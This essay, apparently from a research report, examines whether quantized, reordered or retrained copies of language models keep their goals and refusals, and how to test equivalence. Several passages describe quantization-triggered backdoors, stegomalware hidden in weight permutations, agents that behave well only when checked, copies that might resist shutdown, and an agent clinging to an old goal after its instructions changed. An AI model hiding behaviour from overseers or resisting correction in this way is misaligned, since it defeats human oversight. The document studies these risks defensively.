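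Here $d$ stands for the donor's vectors, $b$ for those of the model being changed, and $a_i$ for the proportions. The method requires no training, and anyone can apply it with an open-source tool. It assumes that words relate to one another in much the same way in both models.

Most other methods involve training. According to research cited in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, replacing a tokenizer entirely requires extensive further training to avoid losing performance, and larger additions to a vocabulary need longer training.

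*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) moved Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 2's vocabulary by replacing its embeddings and output layer with untrained ones, then training the new model to imitate the original. The two models no longer shared the same tokens, so the paper compared their predictions through bytes, the units in which computers store text. Adding up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with the same byte gives the probability of that byte.

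The new model came close to the original on MMLU and on two tests of reasoning and reading, but it did not recover the original's ability to follow instructions. The researchers attribute this to a training objective that doesn't sufficiently preserve structured output. None of the seven benchmarks measures refusal. But models learn both refusal and instruction following mainly in later training, so this result is a reason to test refusal before trusting such a copy.

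A new vocabulary can also make it easier to train one model on another's predictions. *TokAlign* (2025) changed the vocabulary of Pythia, an older family of open models, to match those of more capable models, then trained Pythia to imitate them token by token. After training on 235 million tokens, a Pythia model with 1 billion weights performed about as well as an ordinary one with 7 billion. This large gain came from other models, so the result is hardly a faithful copy of the original Pythia.

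These experiments on moving a model to a new vocabulary measured capability, so they can't show whether the model still refuses what it used to refuse. The closest evidence comes from Budathoki and colleagues, who trained small chat models to imitate larger ones on 15,000 harmless instructions, without changing any tokenizer. Llama's compliance with HarmBench requests rose from 12.2 to 39.8 percent when the training used the chat template, and to 29.8 percent when it didn't. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0 to 51.4 percent with the template, but only to 19.2 percent without it.

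Training with the template also changed the models' refusal directions. The cosine similarity between the new and original directions fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with at least 0.97 after training without the template. It stayed above 0.97 even in the rounded copies that had lost most of their refusals. A vocabulary change that relies on similar training could therefore alter a model more deeply than rounding does, even if all the training examples are harmless.

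Training a model to imitate its original version still does damage, though it should do less than training it to imitate a different model. As a control, Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo to reproduce its own replies to harmless and harmful prompts, with the usual tokenizer throughout. OLMo's scores fell by 2.0 points on MMLU, 4.2 on GSM8K and 6.7 on IFEval.

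## Whether a copy must be bit-identical to keep its goals

Requiring every copy of a model to match the original's weights bit for bit, as someone might do to avoid these changes and preserve the model's goals, is neither necessary nor sufficient for identical behavior. Two weight files can differ in almost every number and still compute the same function, and the same file can produce different behavior depending on the software that runs it and the text it is given.

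### Different weights, same function

Many neural networks contain ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 0.5, a bias of 0.25 and an outgoing weight of 3. For an input of 2, the total is 1.25, and the unit contributes 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 to the next layer.

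Now double the incoming weight and the bias, and halve the outgoing weight. The total becomes 2.5, the outgoing weight is 1.5, and the contribution is still 3.75. For an input of −2, both versions contribute zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, which holds for any positive factor $\alpha$:

$\dfrac{a}{\alpha}\,\text{ReLU}(\alpha w x + \alpha b) = a\,\text{ReLU}(w x + b)$

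Here $w$ is the incoming weight, $b$ the bias and $a$ the outgoing weight. Doubling a binary number changes only its exponent, so with a factor of 2 the outputs agree in every bit unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format. A factor of 3 usually introduces small rounding errors, because a third of a weight often has no exact binary form.

Every hidden unit can have its own scaling factor, so each ReLU network belongs to an infinite family of networks with different weights and the same function. This rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh units, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, because doubling their input doesn't double their output. Most current language models don't use plain ReLU units either, but other parts of them can be rescaled in a similar way. For example, attention multiplies queries by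 keys, so doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves the result unchanged.

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) used changes of this kind to test a method for detecting whether one model comes from another. The method gave a similarity of 1 between each of three models and its altered copy, while the score from a competing measure dropped substantially.

Hidden units can also swap positions within a layer. If each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds the same contributions in a different order. This works for any kind of unit, and a layer with only 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Wood and Stringer (2026) prove in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* that a coordinated reordering can move the contents of every weight table in a standard language model without changing its function.

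The proof assumes exact arithmetic. On a real chip, adding numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, so Wood and Stringer measured how often reordering changed the most likely next token in sentences from Wikipedia. In the worst of five trials at 16 bits, it did so at 1.3 percent of positions in TinyLlama-1.1B and 1.4 percent in Mistral-7B. Rounding the same models to llama.cpp's 8-bit format changed the most likely token at 2.4 and 1.6 percent of positions, respectively. In Mistral, reordering produced a higher KL divergence than rounding, at 0.0019 compared with 0.0010.

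When the TinyLlama test was repeated in 32-bit arithmetic, the top token matched at every position and the KL divergence fell from about 0.0005 to less than a billionth, so the earlier disagreement came from the lower-precision arithmetic. Reordering Mistral's units leaves the model mathematically the same, but it can change the output about as much as 8-bit quantization does.

Rotations change the weights more thoroughly because they mix the numbers together. Suppose the internal state consists of two numbers, 8 and 0, and the next layer multiplies them by weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The result is 4. Rotating the state by 45 degrees turns it into 5.657 and 5.657, and rotating the weights in the same way turns them into 0.141 and 0.566. The result is now 5.657 × 0.141 + 5.657 × 0.566 = 3.9995. The small error comes only from keeping three decimals. For a state $h$, weights $w$ and a rotation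 $Q$,

$(hQ)(Q^\top w) = hw$

because $QQ^\top$ cancels out. Language models also rescale the state between layers according to its overall size, but a rotation doesn't change that size, so the two rotations still cancel.

In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) use this to make quantization easier. Rotation shrinks the outlier of 8 in the example to 5.657, and in a real model it can spread an outlier across thousands of numbers. They rotated Llama-2-7B and then rounded its weights, intermediate results and KV cache to 4 bits with round-to-nearest, which raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 8.37. With SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales outliers without rotating them, 4-bit rounding raised it to 83.12. The rotated weights differ greatly from the original ones but are a much better starting point for a faithful 4-bit copy, so the distance between two sets of weights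 is a poor guide to how differently they behave.

*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways besides scaling and reordering in which different weights can give the same function, though it also proves that some networks have none of these four. In one simple case of such a symmetry, a unit never receives a positive total, so its outgoing weights can take any values without affecting the output.

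### Same weights, different behavior

In earlier experiments, Ollama's default settings lowered one model's score on a math test by about 10 points, and leaving out the chat template nearly tripled another model's compliance with harmful requests, though the weights stayed the same in both cases. Researchers often fail to record these details. Verma cites Pape and colleagues' survey of 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally, which found that only about 36 percent of the papers without published code named the inference engine. A reader who had kept the weights and the paper often couldn't rebuild the original setup.

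The text an agent reads can affect its aims more directly. In the stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift*, the instructions told each agent to maximize profit or minimize emissions, and the agent divided a budget between stocks that served one aim or the other. Drift was

$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \dfrac{B_{\text{assigned}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$

where each $B$ is an amount of money. An agent with 80 percent of its budget in stocks that serve its assigned goal and 20 percent in the others has a drift of 0.2.

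In one test, agents pursued profit for 15 steps, and then researchers changed the agents' instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit with its reasoning mode off, but usually switched to the new goal with it on. A user can turn this mode on without changing any weights. The test used an artificial market and ten runs per condition, but unlike the refusal tests, it measured the pursuit of a goal over many steps.

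### Grades of sameness

"The same model" can therefore mean at least five things:

| Standard | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Every bit of the weights file | The original file in a new engine |
| Identical function | The output for every possible input, in exact arithmetic | A copy with its units reordered |
| Similar probabilities | Next-token probabilities on stated inputs, within a tolerance | Many 8-bit copies on ordinary text |
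| Similar rates of important choices | Rates such as refusal, within a tolerance | Kaya's 4-bit Llama with a forced start |
| Similar pursuit of aims | What the system works toward, including in new situations | None established so far |

A copy has kept the original's goals only if it pursues similar aims in new situations. Matching the original's responses to a fixed list of prompts is evidence of this, but not proof, because goals also guide choices the list doesn't cover. The copy doesn't have to meet every other standard of similarity. It could work toward the same ends while phrasing most of its replies differently, and so fail a strict test of whether its output probabilities match the original's.

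How often a model makes one important choice can be a poor predictor of whether it keeps its goal over a long run. *Inherited Goal Drift* also tested what agents do when a user's message directly contradicts the goal in their instructions. Qwen3-235B ranked third among the tested models at keeping the assigned goal in this test, but it was prone to drift in several of the longer simulations. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually obeyed the user, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen.

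Philosophers of technology have proposed looser standards for when an AI product remains the same product. Ferrario (2025) argues in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a system persists if it performs the same function and keeps the same "trustworthiness profile" and levels, whatever physical form it takes. In one of the paper's examples, a user cares only about accuracy. By that measure, two equally accurate medical systems could count as the same even if they misdiagnosed different patients.

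*Update Opacity* (2026) applies this approach to the European Union's AI Act. It calls an update tolerable if the system still meets conditions set before the update. This is a sensible way to decide whether a product needs reassessment. It would protect a system's goals only if the conditions included good measures of those goals, and existing tests of variants mostly measure refusals, bias and accuracy.

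### The case that equivalent behavior is enough

A goal shows up as a pattern across many choices. An agent told to maximize profit might buy different stocks in two runs, explain its purchases in different words and still pursue profit both times. A model's tokens, and even some of its decisions, can therefore change without its goal changing.

A difference in output does not by itself show that a copy's goals have changed, because an unchanged model's outputs can vary too. In Kaya's tests, two sampled replies from the same weights sometimes got different labels. Models whose units have been reordered are an even clearer example. A reordered copy of Mistral computes the same mathematical function as the original, yet the most likely token changes at more than 1 percent of positions. If each changed token meant a changed goal, listing a model's units in a different order would give it new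 goals.

Functionalism, an influential theory of mind, also supports this side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the view that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain depends "not on its internal constitution, but solely on its function" in a cognitive system. On this view, a desire could survive a move from one chip to another, or from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, if the new state played the same role.

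Functionalism doesn't imply that matching outputs is enough to preserve a model's goals, because a desire's role includes its relations to other mental states, such as beliefs and plans, as well as to behavior. A huge table of stored replies could match a model on every prompt in a test without containing anything that plays the role of a desire. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak equivalence, in which two systems compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strong equivalence, in which they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture.

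A model with rounded weights has the same layers and connections as the original and carries out nearly the same steps, so there is good reason to think its internal organization is similar. There is much less reason to think so of a new model trained only to imitate the original's answers, even if it scores just as well on a behavioral test.

Researchers may eventually be able to check directly whether a copy has kept the original's goals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an internal mechanism, without requiring an explanation of that mechanism. The paper demonstrates the algorithm on toy models and pretrained language models. Applying it to goals would be harder, because researchers would first need a task on which the goal reliably guides the model's choices.

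### The case that it is not enough

Two systems with different goals can behave identically on every test. For example, two networks could differ only in the outgoing weight of one ReLU unit, which is 1 in one network and −1 in the other. The unit has a bias of −1,000, so it outputs zero unless its weighted inputs add up to more than 1,000. If no test input brings the sum above 1,000, the two networks' outputs are bit-identical. When an input does, the unit's contribution to the next layer has opposite signs in the two networks.

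The same thing could happen with agents. One trading agent might aim for profit and another for the approval of whoever checks its work. If the checkers reward profit, both agents would buy the same stocks throughout the test. Their behavior would differ only when nobody is checking, or when the checkers start to reward something else.

Small errors can also add up in one direction. Suppose a million weights each have a rounding error that shifts some behavior by one unit, up or down. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically around $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$ units. If they all point the same way, the total is 1,000,000 units, even though the average size of the error is the same.

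Kaya's experiments on refusal support the concern in a milder form, since the real rounding error shifted Qwen2.5-3B more than any of the six random errors of the same size. Kaya also cites Egashira and colleagues, who prepared models that were harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized. Their work was a deliberate attack, unlike ordinary rounding, but it shows that errors no larger than those of normal quantization can cause a specific, harmful change.

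Counting changed decisions isn't enough to show whether a copy has kept its goals. Felicio cautions that two alterations that change equally many decisions may still differ in "what those changes cost." Two copies could agree on 999,999 decisions out of a million, which rounds to 100 percent, and still disagree on whether to let the operators shut the system down.

### What each side can answer

The better argument for bit identity is that identical bits preserve properties nobody has identified. This argument doesn't require a goal to be located in particular bits. If the weights, software, settings and inputs all match, and the software always performs the same operations in the same order, the copy will do whatever the original would have done, including in situations nobody thought to test. In the silent unit example, an exact copy keeps the outgoing weight of 1 even if nobody knows the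 unit exists. Behavioral tests provide evidence only about the behavior they cover and whatever reasonably follows from it.

A mathematical proof can show that a copy behaves like the original, much as identical bits can. Reordering a model's units completely changes the file's fingerprint, but Wood and Stringer's theorem guarantees the same output for every input, tested or not, apart from finite-precision error. They could make that error very small by using 32-bit arithmetic. Neither rounding to 4 bits nor retraining has a comparable guarantee.

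Those who think equivalence is enough can reply that the example of the two trading agents is less worrying for rounded copies than for models trained separately. Rounding alters the original model's weights without regard to its goals, so it is very unlikely that the errors would produce a new, coherent goal that stayed hidden in every test. Kaya cites research by Peng and colleagues in which random changes to a model's weights within a certain range left its average safety intact.

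This reply is a persuasive argument that rounding won't create an entirely new goal, but rounding could also change the balance between tendencies the model already has. Depending on the method, 4-bit rounding strengthened or weakened the trained preference for pandas, and it undid much of the unlearning when the corrections were small. If developers had suppressed an unwanted goal with an equally small correction, rounding could bring part of it back. A system could also have two goals that usually lead to the same action, and a change in their relative strength would change its behavior only when the goals conflicted.

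A copy can also behave as if its goal has changed when it hasn't. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that GPT-5-mini drifted under one set of instructions but consistently kept to its goal under a clearer set, which stated that the budget included stocks it already held. Other agents put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones. These agents may still have had the assigned goal but misunderstood the task or carried it out badly. A tester who compared only the final portfolios could easily mistake such a failure in a quantized copy for a new goal.

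Much of the disagreement is about how a model's goals depend on its weights. If they depend on large, redundant patterns, ordinary rounding will probably preserve them, and varied behavioral tests should be good evidence of that. If they depend on a few small corrections, a copy could pass many tests and still go wrong in important cases. The experiments on refusal, unlearning and preferences found both robust and fragile behaviors, but none directly measured a goal that shaped a model's whole training.

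### Error correction and long-term lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, would make it technically feasible to lock in a set of values. Locked-in values would keep shaping what an institution or a whole society does for an extremely long time. A digital system could store a detailed representation of complex values, error correction could protect that information from gradual decay, and copies in many places could protect it from local disasters. They argue that the main remaining threats to its stability would be worldwide catastrophes and deliberate intervention.

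The argument about storage is very strong. Suppose that each stored bit has a probability $p$ of one in a thousand of flipping in a given year, which would be terrible for a modern storage system. A simple form of error correction keeps three copies, takes a majority vote on every bit once a year and rewrites any copy that disagrees. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three copies have flipped, which has a probability of

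$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.000003$

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits has 1.12 trillion bits. One copy would collect about 1.1 billion errors in the first year. Taking a majority vote on each bit across three copies would reduce that to about 3.4 million, and across nine copies to about 0.14. With eleven copies, the archive would have one wrong bit roughly every 2,000 years. Error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with far less storage. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, which is why keeping the copies in different places matters.

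Current language models' goals, to the extent that they have any, depend on the same weights as their knowledge and skills, and converting a model to a new format changes those weights together. If a system instead kept its goals in a separate file, and consulted that file correctly whatever else it learned, protecting the file would do much to preserve the goals.

Error correction can't repair such a conversion, because it works by restoring a known original string of bits. A 4-bit file is a new string that somebody created on purpose, so an error-correcting code will preserve it, including every rounding error. If the system continues to learn, its weights also change on purpose, and the code can't distinguish useful lessons from a gradual change in goals.

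A writer in an online discussion titled *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable* makes a broader version of this objection. Another participant had suggested that an aligned AI could build a successor with enough error correction to stay uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. The writer replies that this attributes a "magical quality" to error-correcting codes across different levels of a system's operation. The writer is right that protecting bits doesn't automatically protect what a program does with them, but doesn't show that preserving the whole computation is impossible.

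Maintainers could store the engine, tokenizer, template and settings along with the weights, and write an emulator, a program that imitates the old chip on new hardware. If the emulator performed the same operations in the same order and with the same rounding, it would produce bit-identical outputs for the same inputs. It would probably be slow and expensive, so maintainers would again be under pressure to convert the model to something faster. They could still use the exact copy to check the faster one.

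Even a perfect emulator would preserve only how a model maps inputs to outputs, and an agent's goals can depend on its inputs. The hedge-fund agents got their goal of maximizing profit from written instructions, so an archive of their weights would not contain it. An agent that works for years also needs a record of its plans and decisions, like the one Claude lost to the bug in Anthropic's coding software.

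Philosophers disagree about which part of an AI system is the agent. David Chalmers argues, in the abstract of a talk at Caltech, that what we talk to is best understood as a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than as an abstract model or a piece of running hardware. On that view, stored weights could produce new agents but would not preserve an old one whose conversation was lost. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers a view on which an AI mind consists of the mechanisms in a running model that produce a particular persona across many conversations. On this view, preserving the weights and running them again would preserve much more of the agent. It is easier to say what a copy needs in practice to keep its goals. A goal that came from training requires the weights, and a goal that came from instructions requires both the weights and the instructions.

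Operators could try to prevent drift by regularly restarting the agent from its stored state. This removes any harmful influence in its recent context, but also everything it has learned since the last restart. Giving it a summary of its past work lets it continue, but can also bring the drift back. Similarly, records of a weaker agent's choices led several strong models away from their assigned goal.

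Majority voting would not solve this problem either. Voting works for stored bits because a fault in one copy usually leaves the others intact. But three identical agents that read the same misleading record are likely to make the same mistake, in which case the majority would be wrong.

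## How to test a converted copy, and what repeated conversion adds

Someone who converts a model usually can't prove that the copy computes the same function, so they have to test it. Developers often compare the two models on a benchmark and report something like "negligible degradation". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited 16 such claims from research papers, model pages and software documentation. None came with a numerical tolerance set in advance, and none came with the individual task answers that readers would need to check the comparison. Five gave too little information to assess the numbers.

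### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models behave alike and rejects that assumption only when the results would be very unlikely if they did. With few prompts, the test can miss even a large difference.

Suppose a tester sends 50 prompts to both the original model and its converted copy. Four responses change from refusal to compliance and two change the other way. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these six changes. Six fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly 69 percent of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 90 percent interval for the net shift runs from a 4-point rise in refusals to a 12-point drop, so the result is too imprecise to show whether the refusal rate changed much.

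Kaya had this problem when comparing two versions of Qwen2.5-3B that should have behaved almost identically: a 4-bit copy and a BF16 model with the same rounding errors added to its weights. On 150 prompts, compliance rose by 4.7 points in one version and 0.7 in the other, but the interval for the difference was too wide to show whether the versions behaved differently. On all 562 prompts, the difference shrank to 1.4 points.

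Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of McNemar's test to detect small losses of accuracy. When they quantized the KV cache and the attention calculation in Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy fell by only 0.79 percent, but so many more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right that chance would produce such a result about once in 60,000 tests. This is a good way to detect damage, but a copy may pass only because the test used too few questions.

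### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the true net shift $\Delta$ is at least as large as a tolerance $m$, in one direction or the other. The tester chooses $m in advance, then runs one test to rule out $\Delta \le -m$ and another to rule out $\Delta \ge m$. Each test has a 5 percent risk of a false pass, and the copy counts as equivalent only if it passes both. This is the same as requiring the 90 percent interval for the net shift to lie entirely between $-m$ and $m$, because that interval leaves out 5 percent at each end.

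When both models answer the same $n$ prompts, the width of the interval depends on churn. Kübler and colleagues derive the variance of the net shift, which gives

$d \pm 1.645\sqrt{\dfrac{c - d^2}{n}}$

where $c$ is the churn and $d$ is the observed net shift. With 10 percent churn, no net shift and 562 prompts, the interval is about ±2.2 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 2,700 prompts. If the two models had answered different sets of 562 prompts and each refused about half of them, the interval would have been ±4.9 points, so using the same prompts more than halves the uncertainty.

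For the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B with a forced start, churn was 18.5 percent and the net shift was zero. The formula then gives an interval of ±3.0 points, which matches the one Kaya reports. That is within Kaya's tolerance of 5 points, so the copy counts as equivalent according to the automated judge. The human labels are more trustworthy but covered only a sample of the replies, and their interval of −9.1 to +10.7 points is too wide to confirm or rule out equivalence.

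Planning a test for exactly 2,700 prompts would be a mistake. A copy with no true shift will still show a small one by chance, and any observed shift at all would push a ±1-point interval past a 1-point tolerance. To give such a copy an 80 percent chance of passing, the tester needs about

$n = c\left(\dfrac{2.93}{m}\right)^2$

prompts. At 10 percent churn this is about 8,600 for a tolerance of 1 point and 340 for a tolerance of 5. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses 2.49 in place of 2.93 and describes the result as 80 percent power, but that smaller number gives only about a 60 percent chance of passing. Its published sample sizes should be about 38 percent larger.

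With that correction, showing that a typical compressed model is equivalent to the original within 2 points takes about 3,000 questions on MMLU and about 1,000 on GPQA. GPQA takes fewer, although it is the harder test, because fewer of its answers change between right and wrong. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, which is too few to show equivalence within 2 points if answers change at that rate.

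Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by leaving out prompts whose answers are unlikely to flip. They cut one benchmark almost in half and kept most of the changed answers. This makes sense for detecting lost accuracy. A test of equivalence would also need a different tolerance, because halving the set while keeping every flip doubles the measured shift. Leaving out prompts is also risky when testing refusals, since a change may matter most on the requests a model refuses most firmly.

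### Choosing a tolerance, and behavior too rare to see

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tested 12 models and found significant differences between the two languages for four of them. All 12 still counted as equivalent, because those differences were at most 4.8 points and the tolerance was 10.

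A fixed tolerance works badly for behavior that is rare in the original model. When Kaya let Qwen2.5-3B start its own replies to plainly harmful requests, the original complied with 1.6 percent of them and the 4-bit copy with 4.3 percent. The 2.7-point shift was significant after correction for multiple tests, but its interval was well within 5 points. A 5-point tolerance would therefore count the copy as equivalent, even though it complied nearly three times as often. A tolerance for dangerous behavior should depend on how often the original model shows that behavior.

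Sometimes a test turns up no cases at all. The formula above would then give an interval of zero width, which can't be right. If a behavior has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound of

$p \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

After 562 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 0.5 percent. After 3,000, it could still be 0.1 percent, or 1,000 cases in a million conversations. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million clean tests. The tests also have to be independent and resemble the situations the model will face. A tester learns much less from a hundred rewordings of one request than from a hundred different requests.

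### What a sound test includes

The tester should first record exactly what is being tested, including the weights file, engine, tokenizer, template and settings. A developer can make a model that behaves well at one precision and badly at another, so test results from the original don't establish how the copy behaves. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, points out that compressed copies usually inherit the original's evaluation without being retested, and proposes that every evaluation report include the precision and configuration tested.

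Both models should then receive the same prompts, and so should a variant that ought to be harmless, such as the 8-bit copies Kaya used. For a move to a new engine, the harmless variant could be the original engine with a different attention kernel. If the harmless variant changes 10 percent of the labels, a 12 percent change in the new copy is not a cause for concern by itself, but a net shift well outside the harmless variant's range is.

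Testers should report churn beside the net shift. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, in which typical churn was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical scores, they got different questions right.

Small net differences between two copies can also depend on chance details of the conversion. The same paper compared GPTQ and AWQ copies in eight combinations of model and benchmark, using five random samples of calibration text. In five of the eight combinations, changing the sample changed which method scored higher. A test result for one file therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for another file made with the same method.

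The scoring also has to stay fixed. In a small side experiment on one unchanged model, changing the rule for extracting final answers from identical replies raised the GSM8K score from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

Tests need longer tasks as well as single short replies, because differences can build up over longer work. When Pape and colleagues ran Qwen3 Thinking 30B in six programs, its scores barely differed on GSM8K but differed by 5.7 points, or about ten problems, on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Reasoning models also departed from the reference text much earlier than ordinary models.

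Open-ended questions can reveal problems that multiple-choice tests miss. Ferrara reports that compressed models passed the usual short tests but produced unprompted stereotypes in roughly one in four open-ended answers, in all eight languages tested. The rate stayed between about 24 and 27 percent across compression levels, so it is poor evidence that compression caused the stereotypes. The result still supports including open-ended questions, in several languages, when testing a converted copy.

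Someone who wants to preserve a model's goals would also need to test its values directly, for example with repeated choices between outcomes and long simulations like the one in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Long simulations take a lot of compute, so testers tend to run only a few, which gives weak evidence. If an agent keeps its goal in all of ten runs, the number that study used for each condition, it could still abandon the goal in up to about a quarter of such runs. Thirty runs without a failure would lower that upper bound to about 10 percent.

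Testing more behaviors makes it harder for a good copy to pass them all. A copy with an independent 80 percent chance of passing each of ten equivalence tests has only an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. The remedy is to use more prompts in each test. Dropping the failed tests would leave those behaviors unverified.

### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Testing every copy this thoroughly is expensive, so a quick screen that finds the riskiest ones would be useful. The score that Kadadekar built from changes in refusal wording is meant for this. It uses four features of a model's refusals:

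- the share that begin with the model's most common opening
- the share of openings that are unique
- how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings
- their average length

For each feature, the tester measures the absolute change from the original, $|\Delta f_i|$, and rescales it so that the smallest change in the whole set of copies becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Writing the rescaled change as $\phi_i$, the score is

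$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$

where the name stands for Refusal Template Stability Index. The weight $w_i$ is larger for features that were more closely correlated with lost refusals in Kadadekar's data. Copies that score below 0.10 count as low risk, and those at 0.40 or above as high risk.

Kadadekar left out each copy in turn, recalculated the weights and scales from the others, and scored the missing copy. The screen still flagged all ten of the copies that wrote well but refused much less. But the features and cutoffs came from the full set, and ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 percent.

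The rescaling is another reason the score doesn't carry over to other models or engines. Suppose the share of refusals with the most common opening changes by 12 points in one copy. That change becomes 0.2 if the changes across the set range from 0 to 60 points, but 0.6 if they range from 0 to 20. Anyone who uses the screen elsewhere has to refit the weights and cutoffs on a new set of copies whose losses they have already measured.

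The score also doesn't measure whether refusals become more or less frequent, so a copy that refuses more often in new words could look risky. A copy could also lose refusals but score low because the remaining ones keep the old wording. Kadadekar therefore treats a high score as a reason to test a copy directly, but doesn't treat a low score as proof that it is safe.

### Whether a copy can inherit an evaluation

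The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models that could pose very large-scale risks. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter's rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

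The chapter's rules on risk assessment allow for a model having many versions, though they don't mention quantization. A developer's report must describe the versions on the market and any differences in their risks and safeguards. References to "the model" generally include widely used versions, so a popular 4-bit version from the developer would probably count. The assessment should also take account of the software and computing resources that people will foreseeably use to run the model.

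Developers have to update the report if they have good reason to think that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The code gives a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies as an example. If the developer changed the model deliberately and plans to release the result, it has to finish the new assessment first, though it can reuse parts of the old one that still apply. Whether a 4-bit conversion requires an update depends on whether the change is material, which is hard to know without testing the copy.

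Another provision could let a copy rely partly on its original's evaluation. A developer can skip independent outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code published by FAR.AI, illustrates the idea with a company that shows its largest model is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. The provision compares single versions, so it could apply to a compressed copy as well. There are three conditions:

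1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the risk in question.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference, including in tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A compressed copy would usually meet the second condition easily, since compression tends to lower scores slightly. But a copy can refuse less often without becoming more capable. The third condition could cover this case, but it depends on what the developer knows, and a developer that has never tested the copy's refusals may not know of any difference. The code does require a wide safety margin when measurements are uncertain, and published evidence that some 4-bit copies refuse less could also give a developer reasonable grounds for concern.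 A rule that required a direct test of the compressed version would be clearer.

These duties apply to the developers that sign the code. A volunteer can convert a downloaded model with a single command, and the duties don't by themselves require the volunteer to test the result.

### What happens over many conversions

A copy meant to last for decades may go through many conversions. Rounding a weight to the same grid a second time changes nothing. In the earlier example, rounding to a grid with steps of 0.1 turned a weight of 0.234 into 0.2, and rounding again leaves it at 0.2.

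Converting to a new grid can add error. On the MXFP4 grid from the same example, the values on either side of this weight are 0.1875 and 0.25. Converting the original 0.234 gives 0.25, an error of 0.016. Converting the rounded 0.2 gives 0.1875, an error of −0.0465 relative to the original. Going back to the first grid turns 0.1875 into 0.2 again, so a weight that moves between the same two grids soon stops accumulating error. Errors keep accumulating only if the grids keep changing, perhaps because each generation of chips works best with a different format, or if people also prune or retrain the model between conversions.

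Suppose that each conversion starts from the previous copy and shifts the refusal rate by 2 points. If the directions are random and independent, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical drift after $k$ conversions is $2\sqrt{k}$ points. If they all go the same way, it is $2k$:

| Conversions | Drift, independent directions (points) | Drift, all in one direction (points) | Shift if each copy comes from the original (points) |
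|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| 25 | 10 | 50 | 2 |

Real shifts could combine a random part with a consistent tendency. If they average $b$ points and vary around that average by about $s$, the total after $k$ conversions is roughly $kb \pm s\sqrt{k}$. If $b = 0.5$ and $s = 2$, the total is about 12.5 ± 10 points after 25 conversions and 50 ± 20 after 100. In a long chain, a small consistent tendency contributes more to the total than larger random shifts do.

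This model assumes that shifts add up and stay the same size. They can't do so indefinitely, because a refusal rate can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. A language model that has already changed may also respond differently to the next conversion.

Kaya's altered models weren't chains of conversions, but they give some indication of which pattern to expect. The random errors had an average effect near zero, which suggests the slower drift. Any part of Llama's shift that stayed the same when Kaya reversed the error wouldn't cancel over many conversions, but the interval for that part runs from 6.6 points down to zero, so it may not exist. Retraining is a more obvious source of consistent drift. If each conversion includes training with no examples of refusal, each round could weaken refusal further.

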